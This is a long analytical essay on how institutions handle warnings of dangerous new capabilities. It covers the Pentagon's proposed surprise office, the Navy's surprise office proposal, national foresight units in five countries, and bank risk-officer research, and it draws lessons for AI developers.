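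The order of the announcements caused trouble. On Monday Anthropic revealed a possible attack on the new standards, and on Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to adopt them faster. The companies did not explain until Saturday that the two discoveries were unrelated and that the weaknesses they had reported did not affect the new standards. Until then, even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

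One official could have prevented much of this confusion by reviewing all the planned announcements together, since the companies were already consulting the government about disclosure. Clayton's task force was supposed to coordinate federal work on AI, but his published statement came three days after the NSA's. It is unclear whether he had any part in the earlier statements, or whether anyone in government knew in advance about Anthropic's Monday announcement.

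After the warning, the two companies set an example by bringing forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. They also restricted access to their findings and strengthened the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. They defended the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate work would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

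No government institute is known to have found the weaknesses first or to have predicted when a model would find them. If one of the companies had kept quiet, the other's report would probably still have alerted the NSA. If only one company had found the weaknesses, the government would have depended entirely on that company to report them.

The NSA's advice deals with the broken mathematics, but not with what else unreleased models might do. They can now do original work of this difficulty, and they may be equally surprising in chemistry or biology. The classified hacking tests that the June order set up don't cover those fields. The American AI centre would be a natural place to investigate the models' abilities there, if it had the staff and somebody was waiting for its findings.

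## The Pentagon's plan for an office to handle capability surprise

The warning about cryptography went to the National Security Agency, which could check it and tell others what to do. Seventeen years earlier, advisers to the US Defense Department had proposed a single office, directly under the Secretary of Defense, that would receive warnings of any dangerous new capability and present the Secretary with a choice of responses. The department does not appear to have created it. The older Office of Net Assessment reported to the Secretary but had no duty to propose action, and the department closed it in 2025.

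### Foreseen by somebody

John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, ordered the Defense Science Board's study in 2008. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he also wanted to know how the United States could surprise its adversaries. The board reviewed 18 cases, from Pearl Harbor to China's test of an anti-satellite weapon. Someone had foreseen nearly every one, so the board mostly blamed how leaders had handled the warnings. Leaders had thought the adversary would not dare or the danger was years away, or they had lost the warning among hundreds of others.

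One of the board's examples is Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt responded with a study costing $6,000 a year, a step so small that it put off the real decision. In the board's account, he began what became the Manhattan Project only after Einstein wrote again, a delay of two years.

The board's own table complicates its main finding, because it lists a failure of imagination among the causes of nine of the 18 surprises, including Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The finding could still hold if a junior analyst imagined the attack and the commander did not. But in that case somebody has to make the danger believable to the person in charge, as well as rank the possibilities.

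Ideas for surprises are easy to generate. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), a study for the US Navy, describes how naval advisers recruited creative people from Hollywood, who used the internet to look for ways to defeat important Marine Corps capabilities. College students have also quickly thought up surprises that were easy to carry out. A department that collects ideas like this soon has far more than it can act on.

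### From a signal to a decision

The board proposed five steps for turning a vague possibility into a decision. The drone example is invented.

| Step | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and sifting | Reduce many possibilities to a worrying few | Analysts notice that one hobbyist can fly 200 cheap drones from a laptop |
| Capability projection | Find out what an adversary could do with the technology | Engineers fit the drones with dummy explosives and fly them at a disused airfield |
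| Net assessment | Set that ability against American forces | In an exercise, an air base stops 60 of the 200 drones |
| Options analysis | Compare possible responses without favouring any | Analysts compare jammers, concrete shelters and spreading aircraft over more bases |
| Decision package | Give senior leaders a recommendation, its cost and the alternatives | The Secretary can approve shelters at 12 bases for $900 million |

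Most possibilities should go no further than the first step. Analysts can set one aside to revisit later, follow its commercial development, or pay for a little more research before anyone commits to an expensive experiment. The board adapted these choices from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It also suggested following inventive researchers and the connections between them, because a fixed list of technologies will miss a field that does not exist yet.

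The people who analyze options should have no stake in the result. In the Pentagon, the champion of an idea often compared it with the alternatives himself, and the board found that such comparisons were "gamed" to produce the answer he wanted. An AI developer has the same problem if the team that built a safeguard also judges whether it is good enough.

Somebody also has to run the whole cycle. In 2008 the Defense Department had some parts of it in different places and lacked others, and only the Secretary of Defense was responsible for all of them.

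The board looked for models among organisations that seemed to manage surprise well, including government research groups, companies known for innovative products, British national security planners and successful hedge fund managers. It finished gathering information in August 2008, a month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, so it could not consider how the hedge fund managers handled that shock. Their past success was weak evidence of skill, since a fund can do well for years by luck.

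The military examples are more persuasive. For more than 35 years, a Navy programme had looked for ways an enemy might threaten the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Its staff had access to the relevant secrets, reported to top leaders and had a protected budget. Another Navy group, Deep Red, had produced noteworthy analyses of what adversaries might do, but its influence depended heavily on senior officers' interest. The Army had proposed a similar group but had not funded it.

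### A duty to bring options

The Defense Science Board wanted a Capability Assessment, Warning and Response Office to run the cycle. Its supporting volume described a staff of 100 to 200 professionals, which the board considered small, and a director who would report to the Secretary of Defense and meet him often. A deputy from the intelligence agencies would lead the staff who judged threats, and a deputy with a military background would lead those who worked out responses.

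A cell of intelligence officers inside the office would bring in warnings from their agencies and learn from the office's scanners and engineers which signs those agencies should look for. The board thought this exchange so useful that it wanted a warning cell under the Pentagon's intelligence chief even if the department never created the office.

The duty to supply options was the most distinctive part of the plan. The office might recommend buying new equipment, changing how troops trained or acting directly against the threat. A Secretary who receives only a warning can order a study, as Roosevelt did. If the warning comes with three possible responses and their prices, he can still say no, but he has to reject specific proposals.

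This duty could also delay warnings. Staff may hold back bad news until they have a response to propose, or describe the danger to suit a response they can afford. The board made this more tempting by requiring options that fitted existing budgets. When a threat is developing quickly, an immediate warning without any options may be more useful than one with a full set of options three months later.

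The board wanted red teams throughout the department to suggest what an adversary might do with a technology. It also wanted a strategic red team of five or six people who would report to the Deputy Secretary and challenge national strategy.

Another new body, the Rapid Capability Fielding Office, would carry out urgent decisions. Ordinary weapons programmes took 10 to 20 years, so the department had set up more than 20 organisations to buy equipment faster. These faster programmes had spent about $50 billion between 2005 and 2009, mostly to protect troops from roadside bombs and mines. The board wanted to merge most of these organisations under a permanent core staff of 20 to 25 people, with money they could move freely between purposes. This core staff would form a team for each problem and dissolve it afterwards.

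The fielding office would have answered to the head of acquisition, and the Secretary would have approved each of its projects. The people who gave a warning therefore could not have ordered anyone to build the remedy. This would have protected the department from a warning office that overreacted, but it would have made every urgent case depend on the Secretary's limited time.

The board predicted that much of the department would "see it as their duty to marginalize" the warning office, because its findings would look like criticism of other people's work. The board therefore wanted the office to have a protected budget, so that nobody could punish it for "constructive bad news" by cutting its funds.

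### What the department did instead

*New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (2009), a press article, described the proposed office and its purpose in February 2009, before the board had published its findings. The main report came out that September and the supporting volume in January 2010. By then Young, who had asked for the study, had left the Pentagon.

The department's policy office replied in March 2010 with a short memo, *Final Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force 2008 Summer Study* (Hicks, 2010). Kathleen Hicks, a deputy under-secretary, agreed that many of the dangers remained. She cited the new Cyber Command as an example of the department's response, and wrote that the acquisition staff were already taking steps to speed up fielding. She did not mention the warning office, although the volume she was answering described it in detail. Robert Gates, then the Secretary,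 may have considered the idea separately, but there is no sign that he adopted it.

Gates did adopt a version of the strategic red team. General James Mattis had asked for one to test the assumptions behind the next defence review, and Gates set it up with Mattis as a co-chair. The department acted on cyberattacks, a danger that already had advocates, and on a review already under way, but neither step made anyone responsible for sifting through unfamiliar possibilities.

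The nearest successor was the Strategic Capabilities Office, which the department created in 2012 and the National Research Council treated as the Pentagon's "surprise office". It mainly looked for unexpected uses for weapons the United States already had, so it was better suited to surprising other countries than to receiving warnings about them. It reported to the head of acquisition rather than directly to the Secretary.

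The board returned to the problem of surprise in a 2015 study, which recommended stronger counterintelligence among other measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board on Avoiding Strategic Surprise*. Four years later, the Defense Science Board (2019) took a "quick look" at dangers that the Pentagon might fail to act on in time and regret by 2028. It chose ten areas, including defence against autonomous systems and the resilience of the electrical grid, and announced that further task forces would study many of them. The board had complained in 2009 that the country was studying nuclear dangers instead of dealing with them, but without an office to follow up on its findings, it could do little except conduct more studies itself.

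In early 2026 the Pentagon merged the board with the Defense Innovation Board, a newer group that had drawn on technology and business leaders. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) describes related changes that aligned the Strategic Capabilities Office and the department's main AI office more closely under the research and engineering chief. This may help the two offices work together, but their warnings still go through a manager before reaching the Secretary. The Pentagon had also roughly halved the office that oversees the armed services' testing.

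### The Navy's version

The Navy's top officer asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine capability surprise at sea. The council's 2013 report proposed a "surprise mitigation office" for the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. It adapted the Defense Science Board's five-step cycle, which ends when leaders receive a decision package, into six phases that continue through planning the budget, delivering the equipment and training the crews who will use it. The additions are sensible because a response that a leader approves may still never reach anyone on a ship.

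The council also specified that the international arm of the Office of Naval Research should keep a ranked list of possible surprises and send it every month to the Navy's research chief and the new office, and every quarter to the top officer. It warned that people may neglect scanning unless some organisation is responsible for it. OpenAI's Preparedness team had a similar monthly duty until the company dropped it from its rules in 2025.

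The council considered eight places to put the office, including a new centre, the Office of Naval Research and the Pentagon's own surprise office. It preferred N9I, an existing Navy staff office that already coordinated weapons programmes with different owners. With money short, it thought an entirely new office was unrealistic. It left the final choice to the Navy's top officer.

This was easier to accept than the board's plan, but N9I's main work was overseeing budgets. When a budget is due, its staff would probably put off work on a speculative threat that no programme has asked about. The Navy does not appear to have announced that N9I or any other office took on the job.

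The council's examples also suggest that an office responsible for surprise in general needs a much better way to sift discoveries than the groups it is meant to copy. The council admired the submarine security programme, an Air Force red team that tests whether aircraft can survive, and a missile defence programme that was adapted at short notice to shoot down a failed satellite in 2008. All had support from senior leaders, independence and steady funding, but each also concentrated on a particular mission. A general office lacks the kind of specific mission that helps submarine security staff judge which discoveries matter.

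### The Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment had the direct access to the Secretary that the board wanted. Andrew Marshall ran it from 1973 to 2015, with a small staff and a budget for outside studies. A net assessment compares two sides' forces, including their weaknesses and habits, to judge how they would fare against each other over the long term.

During the Cold War, Marshall argued that the Soviet Union was spending a much larger share of its economy on its armed forces than the CIA estimated. He also argued that the United States could choose weapons that forced the Soviets to spend more. In the early 1990s his office described how precision weapons and better sensors might transform warfare. Admirers credit him with changing American strategy in both cases.

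Marshall's influence came only partly from his access to the Secretary. He also trained or funded many officers and scholars who later took important jobs and brought his ideas with them. This can be very effective over twenty years, but it is too slow for an urgent warning, and no one had to respond to an assessment by a given date.

The Defense Science Board called the office highly respected but found its scope too narrow and its role too informal for managing surprise. Its analysts did not build prototypes or promote particular solutions. Other critics doubted that it was useful at all. Senator Charles Grassley complained for years that it paid for outside studies of little value and neglected the net assessments it was supposed to produce. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office's records were incomplete for about $1 million in contracts with one academic. Because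 most of the office's work was secret, outsiders could not judge how good its assessments were.

In 2013 the Pentagon planned to put the office under its policy chief. The office's supporters in Congress objected, and Congress passed a law to protect its direct reporting line to the Secretary. That line protected the office from other Pentagon officials, but not from the Secretary himself. In March 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's closure and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's priorities. The intelligence community closed its own futures group the same year.

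### Can better organisation make leaders listen?

Scholars of intelligence have long disagreed about how much such an office can achieve. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the crucial mistakes come most often from the leaders who receive information, and seldom from the people who collect it, because leaders are busy and interpret information in light of what they already believe. The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion thirty years later, but Betts did not think reorganisation could solve the problem.

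He argued that each remedy creates a new weakness. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders get so many alarms that they stop responding. An official devil's advocate is easy to dismiss, since everyone knows that disagreeing is the advocate's job. A leader who hears more competing opinions can more easily find one that supports what he already planned to do.

False alarms can be expensive too. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come. The cost helped make its leaders hesitate that October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. Betts accepted that reforms could bring modest improvements, but advised governments to prepare for the failures that reforms would not prevent.

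Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, objected that scholars had concentrated on intelligence failures. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared those failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to defeat or prevent. He found that general warnings were often available before the failures too, but they seldom led to action. Leaders acted when the warning was specific and they were already receptive to that kind of intelligence.

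The Battle of Midway in 1942 illustrates both conditions. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They had the base send an uncoded report that its water plant had failed, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted his intelligence officers and sent his aircraft carriers to wait for the attack. Before Pearl Harbor, American commanders had known that war with Japan was likely, but had no equally clear warning of where it would begin.

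OpenAI's two warnings in the summer of 2026 fit Dahl's account fairly well. Executives received a general complaint before the Hugging Face break-in. The Astra test results in August were more specific, and they arrived while executives still remembered the break-in vividly.

One weakness of Dahl's explanation is that leaders' receptiveness is hard to judge before they act. Calling them receptive only because they responded to the warning makes the explanation circular. It is more convincing when there is independent evidence of their attitude, such as Nimitz's record of relying on his codebreakers.

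Timing is a bigger problem in applying Dahl's findings to new capabilities. Nimitz had a few weeks' notice, which was enough to move ships but not to build them. Preparing for a new weapon can take years, so leaders often have to start while the evidence is still general. The board's prototypes could make a warning specific much sooner. A film of 140 drones hitting parked aircraft is harder to dismiss than a paragraph about swarms, and engineers could make it years before an enemy tried the attack. Betts could fairly reply that a Secretary who watches the film may still order a study instead of starting to prepare.

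## Civilian foresight units in Singapore, Finland, Britain, Canada and the United States

Singapore, Finland, Britain, Canada and the United States each set up a civilian office to study long-term dangers such as pandemics, droughts and ageing populations, and each put it in a different part of government. Finland is the only one of the five where someone must formally respond to the office's work, and even there it is hard to find a budget that changed because of it. The American office closed in 2025, after the official who oversaw it rejected its report.

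| Unit | Where it sits | Who receives its work | Who must respond | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore | Prime Minister's Office | Senior officials and ministries | Nobody, as far as is public | Operating |
| Committee for the Future, Finland | Parliament | Parliament and the government | The committee responds to the government's report | Operating; received a new report in late 2025 |
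| Futures team, Britain | Government Office for Science | Departments | Nobody | Operating in 2025 |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Employment department | Senior officials across government | Nobody, as far as is public | Operating in late 2025 on a tight budget |
| Strategic Futures Group, United States | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The incoming president, Congress and the public | Nobody | Closed in August 2025 |

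### Who has to answer

The Finnish government sends Parliament a Report on the Future in every electoral period. By 2021 it had done so for nearly 30 years, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021). All the ministries prepare the report together, according to the Finnish Government's *Government Report on the Future*. On 21 October 2025, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo presented the first part of the latest report, which contains scenarios for 2045. The record of that sitting, the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025), sets out a plan to send it to the Committee for the Future and give other committees until 1 March 2026 to comment.

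This procedure makes the prime minister discuss distant dangers in public and lets the opposition ask what he will do about them. But everyone involved can meet their obligations just by writing something. The clearest effect is on the foresight work, since the government says its scenarios follow Parliament's resolutions. There appears to be no public record of the committee causing a change in spending.

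A duty to forecast can easily be ignored. The US House of Representatives has required nearly all its standing committees to forecast developments in their fields since 1974. Few do, because nobody holds them to account, according to people interviewed for the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study of eight countries for the British government. Finland's rule probably works better because a specific committee expects a specific document.

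Singapore relies on keeping its foresight unit close to senior leaders. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019) traces the work back to scenario planning in the defence ministry in the 1980s. The Prime Minister's Office got scenario planners in 1995 and the Centre in 2009. The Centre is now part of the Strategy Group, which the head of the civil service leads, according to the Strategy Group's *Who We Are*. The Centre's mission includes communicating what it learns to decision-makers, but no published rule entitles it to a reply from them.

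Singapore also gave a unit in its finance ministry the job of getting futures work into ministries' budgets. This looks like a promising way to give foresight influence, although the School of International Futures, which describes the unit, reports finding no treasury that used its powers to make a government look further ahead when deciding where to invest.

Many senior officials read Policy Horizons Canada's work, but none of them has to respond to it. The unit reports to the employment minister through the department's most senior official, according to its *About Us* page. Its steering committee includes the top officials for finance and the environment and the head of the electronic intelligence agency. An official from the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-chairs the committee. Policy Horizons does not publish commentary on the government's policy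 decisions, so if a department ignores a warning, the public is unlikely to learn of it from the unit.

Britain's futures team advises departments, trains officials and brings together the people who run horizon scanning across government. Departments decide for themselves what to do with the results. A parliamentary committee complained in 2015 that horizon scanning and financial planning were "disjointed", and that nobody in government had a comprehensive understanding of the risks ahead.

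### One warning, five governments

Pandemics make a useful test because all five countries had reason to expect one before 2020.

In 2006 the foresight programme in the British government's science office published a large study of how infectious diseases might threaten the country over the next 10 to 25 years. The government ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest dangers in its first National Risk Register, published in 2008. In October 2016 officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that Britain was not ready for one.

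Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed that officials had fully carried out only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020. Some of the staff who should have done the rest had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, also criticised the government for focusing its preparations too narrowly on influenza. The government had last written a pandemic strategy in 2011. A smaller exercise in February 2016 had dealt with a coronavirus and raised the need for protective equipment and quarantine, but it led to little action.

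This was a "known" surprise in the Defense Science Board's sense, because the danger was near the top of an official list. More scanning would not have helped much. Britain needed a minister who had to explain every year why 14 recommendations were unfinished, and who could keep the staff working on them when something more urgent came up.

The 2008 edition of *Global Trends*, a long-range American report whose later editions came from the Strategic Futures Group, described how a new and highly contagious respiratory illness might cause a pandemic by 2025. It named avian influenza and the SARS coronavirus as possible sources. The report was timed for a new president, but neither he nor anyone else had to respond to it.

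John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza may have had more effect. President George W. Bush read it in the summer of 2005 and told his advisers that the country needed a plan, his homeland security adviser Fran Townsend later recalled. That November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. Bird flu was spreading in Asia at the time, which must have made the book more persuasive.

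Singapore was better prepared, and people there told the School's researchers that earlier foresight work had helped. The country's experience with SARS seems at least as likely an explanation. The disease killed 33 people there in 2003, and the government afterwards built a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases, which opened in 2019. But it did not prepare adequately for an outbreak in the crowded dormitories where many migrant workers lived. Most of the country's infections in 2020 occurred there, and the government later acknowledged that it could have handled the dormitories better.

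In March 2020, Finland opened an emergency stockpile of medical supplies, including masks, some of them old. The stockpile existed because an agency with its own funds had been responsible for maintaining the country's emergency reserves for decades under laws on security of supply. The Committee for the Future therefore deserves little credit for it.

Policy Horizons prepared its study of COVID-19 between March and July 2020, when the virus was already spreading in Canada, so the study came too late to be a warning, though it could help departments think about what would come next. The School of International Futures describes a better example of the unit's anticipation. Policy Horizons studied social trends while officials were interested mainly in the economy and national security, and it already had research to offer when they began to worry about those trends. The account does not identify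 any decision that followed.

An alarming scenario can attract attention without requiring any department to act. In a more recent Policy Horizons scenario, poor Canadians hunt and forage on public land by 2040, ignoring the rules. The unit called this plausible but not desirable. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, described the scenario in an article about the unit's "grim predictions" and its budget, but mentioned no change in policy on poverty.

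### Does it help to be close to the leader?

Specialists often recommend putting a foresight unit near the head of government. The School of International Futures found no single best model, but concluded that closeness to power affected a unit's influence. This is plausible because the head of government can make several departments cooperate on a danger that none of them is responsible for.

The School's own scores fit this conclusion poorly. It rated how much each country's foresight system influences policy, with 5 as the highest score. Singapore got 5, but so did Canada, whose central unit reports through the employment department. The United Arab Emirates got only 3, although its prime minister promotes and funds foresight enthusiastically. So did Malaysia, whose main foresight body was under the prime minister for 25 years, until 2018. The scores are subjective and describe whole systems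 rather than single units, so they can't refute the conclusion.

The School also found that every central unit needed someone to connect it with policymakers. Singapore had Peter Ho, who promoted foresight during 34 years in senior posts. In Canada, the Privy Council Office makes the connection. A unit some distance from the leader can therefore gain access through somebody close to the leader, provided that person wants to hear from it.

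One objection to closeness is that urgent business crowds out long-term thinking. A participant in the School's practitioner workshop complained that "people overload the unit with other capabilities, paralysing the foresight". Singapore has tried to avoid this. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2014* (2014) describes the Centre as free to work on important issues that do not yet seem urgent, but outsiders can't easily check how its staff spend their time.

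Protecting a central unit from daily business creates the opposite problem. Departments told the School that such units' work was often too remote from their own pressures and took little account of how hard a policy would be to carry out. For example, a health official dealing with a winter hospital crisis may find a scenario for 2045 interesting but have no idea how to use it.

The other objection is that leaders close the units they inherit. Britain is the best comparison because it has had units at different distances from the prime minister. Edward Heath created the Central Policy Review Staff at the centre of government in 1971. Margaret Thatcher abolished it in 1983, the year after someone leaked its paper on drastic ways to cut public spending. Tony Blair's Strategy Unit looked as far as 50 years ahead, and the next government disbanded it in 2010.

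The foresight programme in the science office, which the government announced in 1993, has outlasted both. In 2025 the Government Office for Science was still working with the Cabinet Office on an analysis of long-term risks. The programme's distance from the prime minister probably made it less threatening, and a new prime minister had less reason to see it as a predecessor's personal project. That distance may also have made it easier to ignore.

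The Strategic Futures Group was close to the US director of national intelligence, who could decide whether its work was published. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, abolished the group in August 2025 and stopped its nearly finished *Global Trends* report. In a *Fact Sheet*, her office (ODNI) accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda, and said the draft broke professional standards for analysis and "ran counter to all of the current President’s national security priorities".

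Former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change was an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, called the decision censorship in his opinion article *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. Outsiders haven't seen the draft, so they can't judge whether its analysis was sloppy. But conflict with a president's priorities is a strange reason to fault a forecast, because forecasts are most useful when they show that those priorities are wrong.

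ODNI's *2026 ATA* (2026) confirms that the National Intelligence Council, the group's parent, still writes the annual threat assessment, but that assessment does not replace a report that looks 15 to 20 years ahead. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to concentrate on near-term problems. There is no public sign that her successor, Jay Clayton, has restored the group. The Pentagon closed its Office of Net Assessment the same year, so the US government lost two long-range units within months, each closed on orders from the official it reported to.

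Canada's unit has lasted longer outside the leader's office. It began as a policy research group in the Privy Council Office in 1996, became a foresight centre in 2010 and has continued under several governments. Its weakness is its funding, and Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) lists a permanent budget of 3.78 million Canadian dollars a year. The department had been adding 1.5 million in temporary funds but could not keep doing so, and losing them would cut the total by 28 per cent.

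The department therefore asked other organisations for half a million dollars towards the unit. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, was contributing $150,000 in December 2025, according to its *House Standing Committee on National Defence (NDDN) Supplementary Estimates B* (2025). The Western Standard reported a 6 per cent budget increase for Policy Horizons and mentioned both this money and $65,000 from a research council. The two contributions total 5.7 per cent of the permanent budget, so they probably account for the whole increase.

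Funding from users is good evidence that somebody values the work, but it could also make the unit reluctant to study subjects that its contributors would rather avoid. Employment and Social Development Canada plans to cut its spending by $156.8 million in 2026–27 and by $780.5 million two years later, and a small unit that serves the whole government is easy for one department to trim.

Singapore's central unit looks like the exception, since it has kept both its position and its reputation. But the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the Centre has never faced a change of ruling party. We therefore can't tell from its record whether closeness to the leader or political continuity has protected it.

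### What the comparisons rest on

Researchers know little about whether foresight units work. For a study commissioned by the Government Office for Science, the School of International Futures reviewed published work, interviewed people in eight countries and held a workshop with more than 30 experienced practitioners invited from its own network. These methods are good for learning how people run such units and what frustrates them, but nearly everyone involved had a professional interest in foresight, including the School, which advises organisations on it, and the Government Office for Science, which has a foresight team.

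The choice of countries introduced another bias. The School used four criteria to select them, including influence on policy, which it judged beforehand from what it already knew. A study of systems already believed to be successful can show what they have in common, but not whether unsuccessful systems have the same features. The United States scored 4 out of 5 for influence, four years before its intelligence director abolished the Strategic Futures Group.

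The School acknowledged that officials see value in foresight but that direct links to particular policy changes are much harder to show. Some units therefore use indirect measures of influence. Policy Horizons uses its continued existence, the demand for its work and comments from its users, though a unit that tells officials what they like to hear would also do well on all three.

As an example of foresight's value, the School suggested that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other countries. It did not compare Singapore with a similar country that lacked foresight units. Singapore also had very large financial reserves, which it used to support employers in 2009. Long-term thinking may have contributed to the decision to accumulate them, but nobody has traced that decision to a scenario.

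Other evidence has similar limits. The OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (2022) gives examples of "successful foresight institutionalisation" and acknowledges that they are not exhaustive. The OECD also runs a Government Foresight Community for practitioners. *Canada's emerging foresight landscape* (2020) draws partly on informal and indirect observation. A page by OPSI, the OECD's public sector innovation observatory, credits Singapore's Centre with a key role in government-wide strategy, but the page's summary of the Centre's impact does not link any decision to the Centre's work.

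Lists of existing units can also mislead, because they leave out units that have closed. Ross Dawson's *Government Foresight Programs Around the World* (2026) counts 79 bodies in 52 countries and sorts them by how close they are to decision-makers and how permanent they are. Such a count shows that governments keep founding these bodies, which is some evidence that they want them, but it can't show which arrangements last without a record of those that closed.

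A stronger study would take every dated warning that one unit issued over, say, ten years, including those that turned out to be wrong, since a government that acted on every warning would waste a great deal of money. The researchers would decide beforehand what counted as a response, then search budgets and cabinet papers for it. Most of the necessary papers are confidential for decades, which may be why researchers interview practitioners instead.

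### Years and days

Foresight units have much more time than AI developers. Finland's other committees had more than four months just to comment on the latest report. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day, and it had less than seven weeks between the first warning sign and the Hugging Face break-in.

The units also have no authority to make decisions. The Singapore Centre's director can't suspend a housing programme because a scenario looks bad, while a developer can give somebody the authority to stop a training run. Governments are right to be cautious about giving such power to people who describe several possible futures without claiming that any one of them will happen. A test result from an existing model is a much stronger reason to stop something than a scenario is.

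Developers can also check their forecasts sooner. Nobody can judge a Finnish scenario for 2045 until about that year, but a prediction about the next model may prove right or wrong within months. A developer could record who was right and give those people's next warnings more weight. Canada's foresight staff have to judge their work by continued demand and favourable comments from colleagues.

The Finnish procedure would suit the slower part of a developer's work, such as the search for unknown dangers that OpenAI dropped from its rules in 2025. The board could require the chief executive to appear twice a year with a list of abilities that future models might acquire, and to explain what the company was doing about each. The procedure would not have helped the on-call staff at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, who had to decide during an evaluation whether to stop it.

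## Rules on who owns risk: bank risk officers and the new AI laws

Studies of foresight units rest largely on interviews, but researchers can study banks statistically because listed banks publish their accounts, name their executives and have public share prices. US banks with powerful risk officers, or with risk officers who answered to the board, did better than others in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, though it is much less certain that the risk officers were the reason. Among the new rules for AI developers, only the European Union's code of practice clearly requires a company to make particular executives responsible for risk, and it borrows heavily from banking.

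### Three lines

A chief risk officer is the most senior executive responsible for managing a company's risks. In a bank, the officer's staff estimate how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, and object when a department takes on too much risk.

Many banks divide this work according to the "three lines" model. In a bank that sells mortgages, the mortgage department is the first line and is responsible for the risks it takes. The risk officer's staff, the second line, advise the department and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

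Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why a board needs auditors as well as a risk officer. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what managers choose to tell them. The risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how much they can trust the risk officer's methods.

The model has a mixed reputation. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities were blurred, and risk staff and auditors lacked the standing to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. Since 2016 British banks have had to assign each major responsibility to a specific senior manager. Regulators approve these managers and can fine any who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

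### Which banks came through the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index covers whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Pay is a clever measure because a company is unlikely to pay a lot to someone it plans to ignore, whatever their title. OpenAI offered its next head of preparedness $555,000, but by this standard the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what its research chief earns.

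One outcome they studied was tail risk, which is roughly how far a company's shares fall on their worst days. The worst 5 per cent of days would be the 12 or 13 worst in a year of about 250 trading days. A company whose shares fall by an average of 8 per cent on those days has twice the tail risk of one whose shares fall by an average of 4 per cent.

Companies that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and better operating results and shareholder returns. Ellul and Yerramilli had already found a similar pattern in a 2010 working paper on the 74 largest listed companies.

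A study of a crash alone would make any bank that had avoided risk beforehand look good. The 2013 version therefore also covered the whole period from 1995 to 2010, which included long stretches when taking risks was profitable. Companies with a higher risk-management score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets afterwards, so strong risk management did not seem to reduce their profits.

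Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the reporting line itself in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. In a sample of up to 372 US banks, those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. They measured performance by return on equity and by what a shareholder would have earned from holding the shares throughout the crisis, and better performance mostly meant smaller losses. More familiar signs of good governance, such as a large share of independent directors, did not reliably go with better results.

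These studies measure different things. A well-paid risk officer may still need the chief executive's permission to speak to the board, and one who attends board meetings may have no standing with the traders. If both findings are causal, a developer would want a head of safety who is as senior as the head of research and has direct access to the board. OpenAI's head of safety is two levels below the chief research officer.

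### Cautious banks or good risk officers?

A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and refuse to buy risky mortgage securities, in which case the officer gets credit for the effects of the board's caution. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a bank's attitude to risk tends to last. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found that banks whose shares did badly in the financial crisis of 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008.

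Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of the problem by comparing each company with itself in other years. This controls for a company's attitude to risk only if that attitude stays the same. A new chief executive who wants a safer bank might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the promotion would appear to have made the bank safer.

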